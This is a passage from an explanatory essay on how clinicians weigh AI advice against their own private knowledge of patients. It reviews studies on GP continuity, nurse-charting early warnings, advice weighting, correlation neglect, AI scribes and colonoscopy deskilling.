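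The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no information the algorithm lacked. Their advantage was skill in reading the image, which a better algorithm might acquire. The study also defined the right answer as the majority view of five other radiologists, which may favour people trained to read images the same way.

The same paper includes a task closer to sensing the mood of a room, in which people looked at photographs of groups that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. An algorithm using 33 coded features, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72% of the time, while the best set of human guessers was right 67% of the time. The human guesses still helped distinguish successful from unsuccessful groups when the algorithm gave them similar scores, so people had apparently noticed something in the photographs that the 33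 features left out. They may have noticed facial expressions, which a system that takes the whole photograph as input would also receive.

### Years with the same doctor

A doctor who has treated a woman for fifteen years may recognise that a request for a home visit is out of character. If knowing a patient this well improves decisions, patients who keep the same doctor should do better. Norway is a good place to test this because nearly everyone there has a named general practitioner. When a patient changes doctor, the medical record usually moves too, so the new doctor has the patient's history on file but doesn't yet know the patient. An older survey of 133 Norwegian GPs found that getting to know a patient extensively took at least a year and often five.

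*Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality* (Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues, 2021) used national registries covering 4.55 million people to compare the 2018 outcomes of patients in their first year with a doctor and patients who had been with theirs for longer. After more than 15 years with the same doctor, the odds of dying that year were 25% lower, the odds of an emergency hospital admission 28% lower and the odds of using out-of-hours care 30% lower. These differences grew with the length of the relationship. After two or three years, the odds of dying were 8% lower.

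These figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Without it, patients in the longest relationships had four times the odds of dying, largely because they were older (56 on average, compared with 35). Sandvik and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age, sex, education, country of birth, illnesses treated in hospital, how rural the area was and how often the patient saw the doctor. They also adjusted for features of the doctor, such as age and number of patients. Their measure of illness leaves out psychiatric conditions, and they had no direct measure of how settled a person's life was. People with stable homes and jobs may both keep their doctors and live longer.

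Sandvik and colleagues argue that the steady improvement as the doctor-patient relationship lengthens indicates a causal effect. But a hidden difference between patients could produce the same gradient if it also increased with the length of the relationship. *Continuity of care in general practice in Norway* adds that patients on a doctor's list don't always see that doctor, and warns that patients' freedom to switch doctors may bias such results.

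Øystein Hetlevik, one of that study's researchers, later helped show how much the result can depend on how continuity is measured. Many studies use the share of a patient's visits that are with her own doctor. Hetlevik, Holmås and Monstad (2021), in *Continuity of care, measurement and association with hospital admission and mortality*, point out that a patient who suddenly falls ill sees whichever doctor is free, which lowers her continuity score, and that she is also more likely to end up in hospital. Low continuity then appears to cause the admission when the illness caused both.

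To get round this, the study gave each patient a score based on how often the doctor's other patients managed to see their own doctor, so what had happened to the patient herself did not affect it. Among 757,873 people aged 60 to 90, a rise of 0.2 in the usual score, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with 8.1% fewer emergency admissions for conditions that a GP can usually manage. With the new score, the figure was 1.9%, and the link with mortality disappeared.

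This result doesn't refute the study by Sandvik and colleagues, which counted years rather than visits. The new score also measures how much continuity a practice offers, not how well a doctor knows one patient, so it could miss a benefit that depends on a particular relationship. But the result suggests that a large part of the usual association comes from patients' health rather than from what their doctors know.

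A later study, *Continuity and breaches in GP care and their associations with mortality* (Pahlavanyali, Hetlevik and colleagues, 2024), looked directly at patients who changed GP. It followed people with asthma, diabetes, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Patients who saw their own GP for fewer than a quarter of their COPD visits were 47% more likely to die within two years than those who did so for at least three quarters. There was no clear link for asthma. But across all four conditions together, changing GP did not significantly affect mortality. The researchers think that shared records and well-organised care may make up for the lost relationship. If so, much of what protects these patients is information that a doctor can pass on and that a hospital could also supply to a model.

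None of these registries records what a doctor knew about a patient or how she used that knowledge. *Continuity of care and patient-reported experiences in Norwegian general practice* notes that such studies infer the doctor-patient relationship from repeated contact. Even if long relationships save lives, they might do so because patients trust the doctor, take their medicines and call sooner, rather than because the doctor makes better decisions.

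### Nurses' worry as data

A ward nurse who thinks a patient "looks wrong" may not be able to explain why, but she will probably check on him again. She might retake his blood pressure after an hour instead of four, or add a comment to his chart. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* reports that nurses document such concerns throughout the electronic record, where colleagues rarely look at them.

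Sarah Rossetti, a nurse and informatics researcher at Columbia University, and her colleagues built a warning system called CONCERN that uses these traces. A machine-learning model calculates a risk score from patterns in nurses' charting, including how often and when they assess a patient. The score updates every hour, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Doctors and nurses see it in the patient's record as low, increased or high.

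Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested CONCERN for a year in two large American health systems. They randomly assigned whole hospital units to use CONCERN or continue usual care. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients in palliative care or with do-not-resuscitate orders. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital was 35.6% lower in the units with CONCERN. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, a difference of about one death per 250 patients. Stays were also shorter in the CONCERN units, and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower.

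Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%. This fits the idea that teams acted sooner on patients who were getting worse, though in many trials such a rise would be a bad sign.

The nurses in the comparison units presumably worried about their patients just as much. The main difference was that the system made the worry visible to the whole team. The trial suggests that the nurses' concern contained useful information their colleagues had been missing. It also shows that a computer can use tacit knowledge without anyone putting it into words, as long as the knowledge changes what people do and the change is recorded.

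The trial compared CONCERN with usual care rather than with an equally prominent warning based on pulse and blood tests, so some of the benefit may have come from having a clear alert. According to NEJM Journal Watch, such alerts have had mixed results elsewhere, so this is less likely to explain the whole effect. Nurses may also check a patient more often because a doctor has ordered it, in which case the system is partly detecting the doctor's concern.

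CONCERN depends on nurses continuing to use their own judgement, so it hasn't replaced that judgement. Rossetti says the system would not work without their expert opinions. If nurses began to rely on the score to decide whom to check, their charting would reflect the score rather than their own worry, and the warning would lose its value.

### Which private information has been shown to help

The evidence is much better for some kinds of clinical knowledge than for others.

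| What the clinician has | Relevant evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from asking, examining or reading further | Emergency doctors could tell apart bleeding patients with identical scores | Good evidence that something beyond the score helped, but not of which facts |
| A nurse's unstated worry | The CONCERN trial | Good evidence from one large trial on hospital wards |
| An expert eye for an image | Radiologists corrected some errors that eight algorithms shared | Evidence of skill, not of private information |
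| Long acquaintance with a patient | Norwegian registries | An association that may come largely from differences between patients |
| Impressions from an unstructured conversation | Interview experiments with students | Can reduce accuracy while leaving people confident |
| A therapist's sense of timing, rupture or what a silence means | Therapists' own accounts | Widely believed, but untested in these studies |

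Weiner's recordings of ordinary medical visits fit the first row, since problems improved more often when the plan accounted for the patient's circumstances. The best-supported kinds of knowledge are also the easiest to supply to a model, because someone can type that a patient takes a blood thinner, and software can count how often a nurse checks on him. The skills therapists consider most human have the least supporting evidence, partly because success is hard to define.

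Researchers could still apply the swap test to part of a therapist's judgement. They might ask several hundred therapists to predict which patients will drop out within three months, pair patients with the same questionnaire scores, attendance and homework record, and swap the predictions within each pair. If the real predictions fitted the outcomes better than the swapped ones, the therapists would have been using information missing from the record. However, a therapist who expects Marta to leave may act to prevent it, and if Marta then stays, the prediction will count as wrong even though it was useful.

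## Why over-reliance does more harm as dependence on missing context grows

Marta's therapist will probably settle somewhere between her own view and the AI's, rather than accept or dismiss its answer outright. The more weight she gives the AI's answer, the closer she ends up to it. A weight that serves her well on one kind of question can do harm on another, even if the AI uses its input equally well on both. Simple algebra shows why, though it relies on an assumption about how people behave.

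### A worked illustration

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose the answer to a clinical question is a number, such as how likely a patient is to drop out of treatment on a scale from 0 to 10. The right answer is X + U, where X is the answer that follows from the AI's input and U is how much the missing context changes that answer. The AI uses its input perfectly, so it advises X. The clinician has information about U that the AI lacks, so her own estimate is X + U + e, where e is a random error. U and e each average zero, and X, U and e are independent.

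Let v be the variance of U. It measures how much the missing context usually shifts the answer, so it represents the task's dependence on that context. Let s² be the variance of e, which measures how inaccurate the clinician is when she works alone.

If she gives the advice a weight of w, between 0 and 1, she settles on wX + (1 − w)(X + U + e). Subtracting the right answer leaves (1 − w)e − wU. The advice therefore removes a share w of her own error, but it also removes the same share of what she knew about the missing context. Squaring this and averaging over many patients gives her expected squared error:

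w²v + (1 − w)²s²

Suppose a therapist gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.7. Marta's notes point to a risk of 3, which is the AI's estimate, but what happened in the fifth month adds 2, so the right answer is 5. Her therapist's own estimate is slightly too high, at 5.5. After taking the advice, the therapist settles on 3.75, and the error grows from 0.5 to 1.25. Another patient's notes also point to 3, and his history adds nothing. The therapist first estimates 4, the advice brings that down to 3.3, and the error shrinks from 1 to 0.3.

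The expected squared error is smallest when the weight is s²/(v + s²). The table shows what happens when s² is 1 and the clinician always uses a weight of 0.7.

| Dependence on missing context (v) | Best weight | Error at the best weight | Error at a weight of 0.7 | Error without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 2.05 | 1 |

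When v is 0.25, this clinician slightly under-relies on the AI but loses almost nothing. When v is 1, she over-relies on it but still does much better than she would alone. When v is 4, the same reliance doubles her error compared with working alone. She breaks even when v is about 1.86. For any values of v and s², the advice does harm once a clinician gives it more than twice the best weight.

As v grows, the largest reduction in her error that the advice could provide falls from 0.80 to 0.50 and then to 0.20. Meanwhile, the error added by using 0.7 instead of the best weight rises from 0.01 to 0.08 and then to 1.25. This added error equals the squared gap between the two weights multiplied by v + s², and both factors increase with v.

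The result depends on the assumption that the clinician's weight doesn't fall as v rises. If she cut it from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2, she would get the lowest possible error in every row, and the AI would always help her.

The result also holds only if the clinician's own judgement stays accurate on the harder tasks. Sceptics about clinical judgement would say that s² is often large, especially for hunches about what a patient's silence meant. If s² and v are both 4, giving the advice a weight of 0.7 cuts the clinician's error from 4 to 2.32. If s² rises in step with v, that weight may never become harmful, because it does harm only when v exceeds about 1.86 times s². So a task's dependence on missing context makes over-reliance dangerous only where the clinician has a fairly good idea of what that context implies. The emergency doctors who could tell apart bleeding patients with identical scores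 had some idea, but nobody has measured whether Marta's therapist does.

Real AI systems also make mistakes with the input they do receive, which lowers the best weight further.

### Whether people adjust the weight

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested whether people adjust the weight they give an algorithm's prediction to suit each case. They suspected that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's using the same weights every time, whether or not they have valuable private information. They call this naïve advice weighting.

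In an invented example, an algorithm predicts that each of two men will stay on a ward for four more days. The doctor has no special information about the first man, but she has a vague feeling that he will stay six. She expects the second man to stay ten, because she has just heard that the daughter who was going to look after him at home has broken her hip. If she averages her predictions equally with the algorithm's, she gets five days for the first man and seven for the second. Four and ten would have been better. Averaging moves her away from the algorithm for no good reason in the first case, and in the second it removes half of the extra time she had added because of the daughter's injury.

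In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed people an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. As the researchers had expected, participants tended to rely on the algorithm too much in some cases and too little in others, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The researchers then tested showing people which data the algorithm used, without explaining how it combined them. This cut prediction error by 25%, apparently because people could judge when they had something to add. In a further experiment, they discouraged averaging and steered participants towards departing from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, which cut error by 34%. With this approach, the doctor on the ward would leave the first man's prediction at four, since she can't point to anything the algorithm lacks, and change only the second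 man's.

This is good evidence for the assumption behind the illustration, but the task was predicting demand for products. Clinicians train for years to look for exceptions, so they may be better at noticing when a patient doesn't fit the advice. They may also see too many exceptions, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded about clinicians who were free to overrule a formula. A forecast can also be adjusted by degrees, whereas a doctor must either admit a patient or not. Giving the advice slightly too much weight therefore makes no difference for most patients but reverses the decision for a few.

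### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

An experiment with professional radiologists points the other way. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists through companies that supply remote X-ray readings and asked them to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The radiologists received the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI, trained on about 250,000 X-rays, gave a probability for each of several chest conditions. The history, which the AI never received, consisted of the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results.

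Most of the conditions had no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared each answer with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not make the participants more accurate on average, even though they moved their own probabilities towards the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was highly confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also made unsure radiologists more accurate and confident ones less accurate.

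Clinical history, by contrast, did improve accuracy, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. Somebody had already written that information down, though, unlike the meaning of Marta's politeness.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their statistical analysis that the radiologists generally gave the AI too little weight, which counts against the idea that clinicians defer to machines by habit. In the illustration, a clinician who gives the AI less than the best weight is still always better off than with no advice, and Agarwal and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their theory. Giving the AI too little weight can therefore explain why the radiologists gained less than they could have, but not why the AI made some of their readings worse.

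Part of the explanation could be that radiologists give the AI's prediction too little weight on average but too much for some patients. If a radiologist shifts her assessment toward the AI's prediction by a similar amount every time, she will gain too little when the prediction is confident and lose something when it is uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues mainly blame a different mistake, which is that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence when both came partly from the same image.

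The experiment comes close to a clinical test of the fixed-weight assumption, because it varied whether radiologists had information that the AI lacked. The AI never received the patient's history, while radiologists had it in two of the four conditions. The history made their own judgement more accurate, so they should have given the AI's prediction less weight when they had it. The average benefits of AI and of history, taken separately, don't show whether they did. That would require comparing the weight radiologists gave the AI's prediction with and without the history.

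Experts may give too little weight to a system that outperforms most of them because they overestimate the accuracy of their own information. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a study of fact-checking, that this was the main reason people responded too weakly to AI, and that distrust of the AI mattered less. In the illustration, a clinician with this fault might think her s² is 0.25 when it is really 1. With v at 1, she would give the AI a weight of 0.2 when the best weight is 0.5. If therapists have the same fault, some of them will under-rely on AI for the tasks where they feel they know the patient best.

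### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint line on an X-ray that suggests a collapsed lung, and the AI also reports a collapsed lung. If the line is only a fold of skin, the radiologist and the AI may have made the same mistake for the same reason, even though their agreement feels like a second opinion. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for treating pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source.

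A doctor who mistakes an AI's agreement for an independent opinion can greatly overestimate the chance of disease. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both assess the patient using separate evidence and both flag the disease, the chance is 83.1%. Amin and colleagues use these figures to show how much an independent opinion can add. But if the AI has only the doctor's own evidence and flags exactly the patients she flags, its agreement adds nothing. The chance is still 6.5%, while a doctor who thinks the AI's opinion is independent will believe it is 83.1%.

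To study the problem more generally, Amin and colleagues treat the evidence about a patient as a large number of small cues. The doctor averages the cues she has, and the AI averages the cues it has. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the doctor already has. They measure the strength of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. If the doctor wrongly assumes that there is no overlap, her expected squared error is

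1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

where τ_A is the precision of the AI's evidence, and T is the sum of that precision, the precision of the doctor's own evidence (τ_H), and the precision of what anyone would assume about the patient beforehand (τ_0).

The table applies their formulas to a case in which τ_0 and τ_H are both 1 and τ_A is 0.5, so the AI's evidence is half as strong as the doctor's.

| Share of the AI's cues the doctor already has | Error if she allows for the overlap | Error if she ignores it | Error without AI |
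|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

At 20% overlap, ignoring the overlap barely worsens her judgments. At 90%, the AI adds almost nothing to what she already knows, and counting the shared cues twice makes her worse than she would be alone. In general, an AI can make a doctor who ignores overlap worse only if she already has more than half of its cues. Even then, the AI helps if it is strong enough that τ_A exceeds (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

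This threshold rises with the doctor's own knowledge. If λ is 0.75 and τ_0 is 1, the AI's precision must be above 1 to help a doctor whose precision is 1, but above 2 to help one whose precision is 3. So where the overlap is large, a doctor with a lot of private information needs a more precise AI before its advice helps her.

Correlation neglect differs from missing context because it concerns information that the clinician and the AI share, but the two can occur together. The therapist wrote the notes on Marta's last three sessions, so she already knew every fact about Marta in the AI's answer. If she reads the answer as independent confirmation that Marta is doing well, she counts the homework and the questionnaire twice. She also gives less weight to the fifth month, which she counts only once because it isn't in the notes. The overlap isn't complete, because the AI adds general knowledge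 about depression from its training, some of which may be new to her. The overlap would be much smaller if a hospital system that had processed ten years of records were advising a doctor who met the patient that morning.

The paper is theoretical and presents no new data. The evidence that clinicians make this mistake comes mainly from the radiology experiment, in which the AI analysed images. It is a reasonable conjecture that therapists make the same mistake with a language model's written answer.

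Amin and colleagues also prove a result that applies to any way of misusing advice. The benefit of AI assistance equals the most its information could add to what the human already knows, minus the loss from using it imperfectly. In the earlier illustration, when v was 4, the AI could reduce the clinician's error by at most 0.20, but the loss from her fixed weight was 1.25.

Better AI systems won't necessarily solve the problem. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap depends mostly on the field of work and stays about the same from one generation of AI to the next, unless the AI gets access to new kinds of information, such as video. Even so, they theorize that a sufficiently strong AI eventually does better alone than with a human who keeps counting shared evidence twice, an outcome they call inevitable. But the AI in their theory can use only the cues available to it, so it may never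 become strong enough where most of the deciding cues are unavailable. This could well be true of questions about ruptures in therapy.

### When knowing one's own accuracy isn't enough

A clinician who knows how reliable she and the AI each are can still run into these problems, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider yes-or-no questions on which the human and the AI each give calibrated probabilities, meaning that among the cases each rates at 90%, the answer is yes 90% of the time. A rule for combining their probabilities might be to average them, or to trust whoever is more confident. Peng and colleagues prove that any such fixed rule will do worse than both the human and the AI in some possible situation, unless it essentially always follows the same one.

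In a simple hypothetical example, a doctor and an AI each assess the same 200 patients for an illness. The doctor gives 100 of them a 90% chance of being ill, and 90 are. She gives the other 100 a 40% chance, and 40 are. The AI's probabilities are just as well calibrated, but the two disagree on 20 patients, with one giving a 90% chance and the other 40%. None of these 20 patients is ill.

The doctor and the AI each classify 150 patients correctly on their own. If they trust whoever is more confident, they declare all 20 disputed patients ill and get only 140 right. Averaging their estimates gives the same result, because the average of 90% and 40% is above 50%. They would do better if they knew that the patients they disagree about are never ill. This can't be learned from their separate track records, so someone would have to compare both sets of predictions with the outcomes for the same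 patients.

The theorem concerns what anyone can guarantee in every possible situation, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It allows one exception, when one party is completely certain and its certainty is always justified. The other can then safely defer to it. For example, a doctor could follow an algorithm except when she is sure it is wrong, as with Meehl's professor and his broken leg. A therapist who suspects that Marta is withdrawing rarely has such certainty. She also seldom finds out which of the two readings was right, so she has little chance to learn how her mistakes and the AI's are related.

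### What written advice may add

The experiments and theories above mostly involve AI that gives a number. Language models usually give paragraphs, and there are several reasons to think paragraphs make it harder for a clinician to judge how much weight to give the AI's advice.

Fluent text may hide omissions. An empty box on a form shows that something was left out, but a well-written paragraph about Marta's progress can omit the three-week absence without leaving a visible gap. This is a conjecture, as is the related worry that fluent text strengthens automation bias. The nearest evidence is that the forecasters improved once they could see which data the algorithm used. Their improvement shows that it helps to know what is missing, but not that fluent text hides it.

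Language models' answers may also seldom mention what information is missing. The evaluation of personal health records showed that such omissions happen, but not how common they are in practice. Better training could make them rarer, but only helps up to a point. In the illustration, the AI's advice is X whatever the value of U. An AI that had learned how much patients with similar notes differ could warn that v is large, which would be a good reason to give its answer less weight. But it couldn't identify the patients for whom U is large, because nothing in its input distinguishes them. A standard warning at the end of every answer would be even less useful, because it would be the same for a question about sleep hygiene as for one about suicide.

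Seeing the advice first may change the clinician's own opinion before she weighs it against the AI's. In what psychologists call anchoring, the first figure or opinion people come across pulls their later judgement towards it. Once Marta's therapist has read the words "strong therapeutic alliance", she may remember the completed worksheets more readily than the fifth month. Suppose reading the answer moves her own estimate 40% of the way towards the AI's without her noticing, and she then deliberately gives the two estimates equal weight. The total weight on the AI's advice is 0.7, though she believes it is 0.5. It is also a conjecture that language models affect clinicians in this way.

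She could guard against this by forming an opinion before she reads the answer, but she might then give the answer too little weight. Yaniv (2011) reported three studies in which some participants received other people's opinions without first being able to form their own. These "blindfolded" participants made more accurate estimates than those who could form an opinion first, who clung to it and underused other people's opinions. The blindfolded participants were also less confident and didn't realise they had an advantage.

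The order may matter less than either account suggests. In the radiology experiment, one group always assessed each patient without the AI before seeing its predictions, and Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence of order effects on diagnostic quality.

If forming an opinion first does make people hold on to it, it lowers the weight they give the advice on every question alike. A clinician who lowered that weight from 0.7 to 0.3 would cut her expected squared error from 2.05 to 0.85 when v is 4, but raise it from 0.21 to 0.51 when v is 0.25. Writing down her view of Marta before opening the AI's answer might help the therapist hold on to what she remembers from the fifth month, but it would also help her hold on to a mistaken hunch.

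## Over-reliance observed in clinicians and patients

The forecasters and radiologists in the experiments on weighting mostly received numbers from an AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial published in NEJM AI in 2026, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues offered physicians advice from ChatGPT after deliberately introducing errors into some of it.

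### Physicians given advice with planted errors

The researchers recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients described in writing. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases for half the physicians, chosen at random. The other half received recommendations without planted errors. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each physician was in, graded the diagnoses, the evidence offered for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

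Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those offered the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The scores cover all six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If the errors affected accuracy only in those three cases, accuracy there fell by about 28 points.

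This is a large effect, but because no group worked without advice, the trial can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the help given by correct advice. It also can't show whether the training was useful, since everyone had it. The physicians had no reason to expect that half the recommendations would be wrong. Some of their trust may have been reasonable given how ChatGPT usually performs, though the case descriptions should have given them reason for doubt.

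A written case contains nearly all the relevant information, so the task depends very little on missing context. The trial tests whether doctors check advice against facts they can read, but not what they do when they have information the model lacks, as Marta's therapist does. Such information might protect them, because a doctor who knows that a patient has stopped taking his tablets has a specific reason to reject advice based on the assumption that he takes them. But advice that is wrong because of a missing fact usually fits everything in the record, so a doctor who checks it against the record will find no error.

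People may be more likely to defer to AI advice if they read it before forming an opinion. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both physicians and lay people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. A language model's explanations had a particularly strong effect on the physicians, which is some evidence that written advice anchors clinicians. Agarwal and colleagues found that order had no effect on radiologists' diagnostic quality, but their AI gave only probabilities.

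### Correct advice that made little difference

Physicians can also fail to benefit from a model that is usually right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) studied 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine, comparing those who had a language model with those who had only conventional resources. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model alone was 90% accurate, but having it did not significantly improve the physicians' accuracy or save them time.

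Some physicians may have read the right answer and rejected it, which would be under-reliance. Others may never have received it because of how they asked. A doctor who asks only whether a drug could cause the patient's rash gets a narrower answer than a researcher who pastes in the whole case and asks for a diagnosis. In the Pakistani trial, physicians' questions couldn't limit what they received, because the researchers supplied finished recommendations.

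Artsi and colleagues nevertheless see signs of over-reliance, because doctors who had seen a model's list of possible diagnoses were more likely to settle on a narrower list of their own. A doctor could show both faults at once by ignoring the model's best suggestion and still not thinking further about conditions it didn't mention. Neither trial measured how much weight the physicians gave the advice in each case, so neither can show whether that weight stayed about the same across cases.

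### More symptoms in the notes, fewer diagnoses

A clinician can also rely on AI without asking for its opinion, for example by assuming that a note drafted by an ambient scribe includes everything important. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from adults' annual check-ups at two health systems in eastern Massachusetts. The notes came from four groups of about equal size: visits with an AI scribe, visits with a human scribe, visits with no scribe during the same period, and visits with no scribe from the year before. The researchers matched the groups on age, sex, race and previous depression. They had GPT-4o rate the symptoms in each note from 0 to 10 in six areas, one of which covers negative emotions such as fear and sadness.

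| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period | No scribe, year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of note (characters) | 13,629 | 16,252 | 7,932 | 7,489 |
| Average rating for negative emotions | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| Visits with a depression diagnosis code | 9% | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Visits with an antidepressant prescription | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Visits with a mental health referral | 3% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
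| Visits with any of these three | 14% | 17% | 17% | 16% |

The AI-scribed notes were rated highest in all six areas. Human scribes wrote longer notes that were rated lower, so length alone doesn't explain the ratings. Yet the visits with AI scribes were the least likely to include a diagnosis, prescription or referral, with adjusted odds 17% lower than in visits without a scribe during the same period.

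The Psychiatric News headline *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* overstates the findings of Castro and colleagues, who report only an association, nearly all of it from the diagnosis codes. Overall rates of antidepressant prescriptions and referrals did not differ significantly between the groups. New antidepressant prescriptions were less common with an AI scribe than in the year before (52 vs. 88), but not significantly less common than in the other groups from the same period.

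Even after matching, the groups also differed in their history of depression. In the AI group, 17% of patients had a depression code from the previous two years, compared with 19% or 20% in the others, and an earlier diagnosis was by far the strongest predictor of a new code, prescription or referral. The researchers adjusted for this, but had no data to adjust for differences between the doctors. Doctors who adopted scribes early may have used fewer codes even without them. Most of these patients were not depressed (only 5% scored 10 or more on the depression questionnaire), so a missing code doesn't necessarily mean that a doctor overlooked an illness.

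Castro and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less active when software writes the note, much as pilots lost some proficiency after autopilots arrived. Visits with human scribes showed no similar drop, so not typing can't be the whole explanation. Doctors may pay closer attention to a scribe's draft than to a machine's, but the researchers could not observe this.

### When a note loses the reason for a decision

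The scribe study did not examine whether the notes recorded why doctors chose or rejected a treatment. Omitting those reasons could do more harm than omitting a symptom, because the patient can usually report the symptom again.

Suppose a man tells his family doctor that he sleeps badly, feels low and has lost interest in football. She decides against an antidepressant because he took one four years ago, became unusually cheerful within a month and spent his savings in a week. She suspects bipolar disorder, in which an antidepressant can trigger mania. They have talked about that week before, and neither mentions it today. She says only that she would like to hold off on tablets and see him again in a month. The AI scribe's draft lists his three symptoms, no medication and the follow-up appointment. She reads it, finds nothing wrong and signs it.

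Six months later the man sees a different doctor, who asks a model connected to the record what to do. The record shows several symptoms of depression and no treatment, so the model suggests an antidepressant. Only the first doctor knew the reason not to prescribe one. Neither the model nor the new doctor has that information, so the new doctor has no grounds to overrule the advice. Comparing the note with a recording of the first visit wouldn't reveal the reason either, because nobody said it aloud.

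The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy points out that a psychologist can't detect an omission without knowing what should be there. In the example, only the first doctor could have detected the omission, when she read the draft. A doctor who writes her own notes may also leave out her reasons, as Marta's therapist did with "brief dip, resolved". But she at least has to decide what to put down when she starts from an empty page, whereas she may not if she starts from a draft that looks complete.

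It is unclear how often AI scribes drop reasons. KevinMD's *The hidden risks of AI generated progress notes in psychotherapy* (2026), an opinion article, claims that clinicians frequently find such notes technically accurate but hollow, because they record symptoms and interventions but leave out the patient's experience. For a related task, Artsi and colleagues describe a study by Williams and colleagues of hospital discharge summaries that GPT-4 wrote for 100 emergency visits. Of these, 47% omitted something clinically relevant, such as a heart murmur or a specialist's consultation, and 33% had no errors. GPT-4 is several generations old, and better models probably omit less of what is in their input, but they still can't include reasons the doctor did not share.

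### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Reliance on AI might also weaken the judgement clinicians need to notice its mistakes. The best-known evidence for this deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

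Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to The Hospitalist, the rate fell in every centre, though by very different amounts.

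The study was observational and did not randomise centres to use AI, so the patients, the season or the workload may have changed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. A figure from Healthcare in Europe supports his caution, as doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations that did use AI, which is also below the original 28.4%. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Earlier trials found that AI raised detection, but Yuichi Mori, one of the study's researchers, suggests that they would have exaggerated its benefit if exposure to AI had already weakened doctors' unassisted performance.

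Later studies have not found the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) covers 4,712 patients at one Japanese centre over the three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Half of the patients were examined without AI. Detection in those examinations did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved over time. Like the Polish doctors, these doctors were still using AI in other examinations, so the result challenges the Polish finding fairly directly. However, improvement from three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a small loss of skill.

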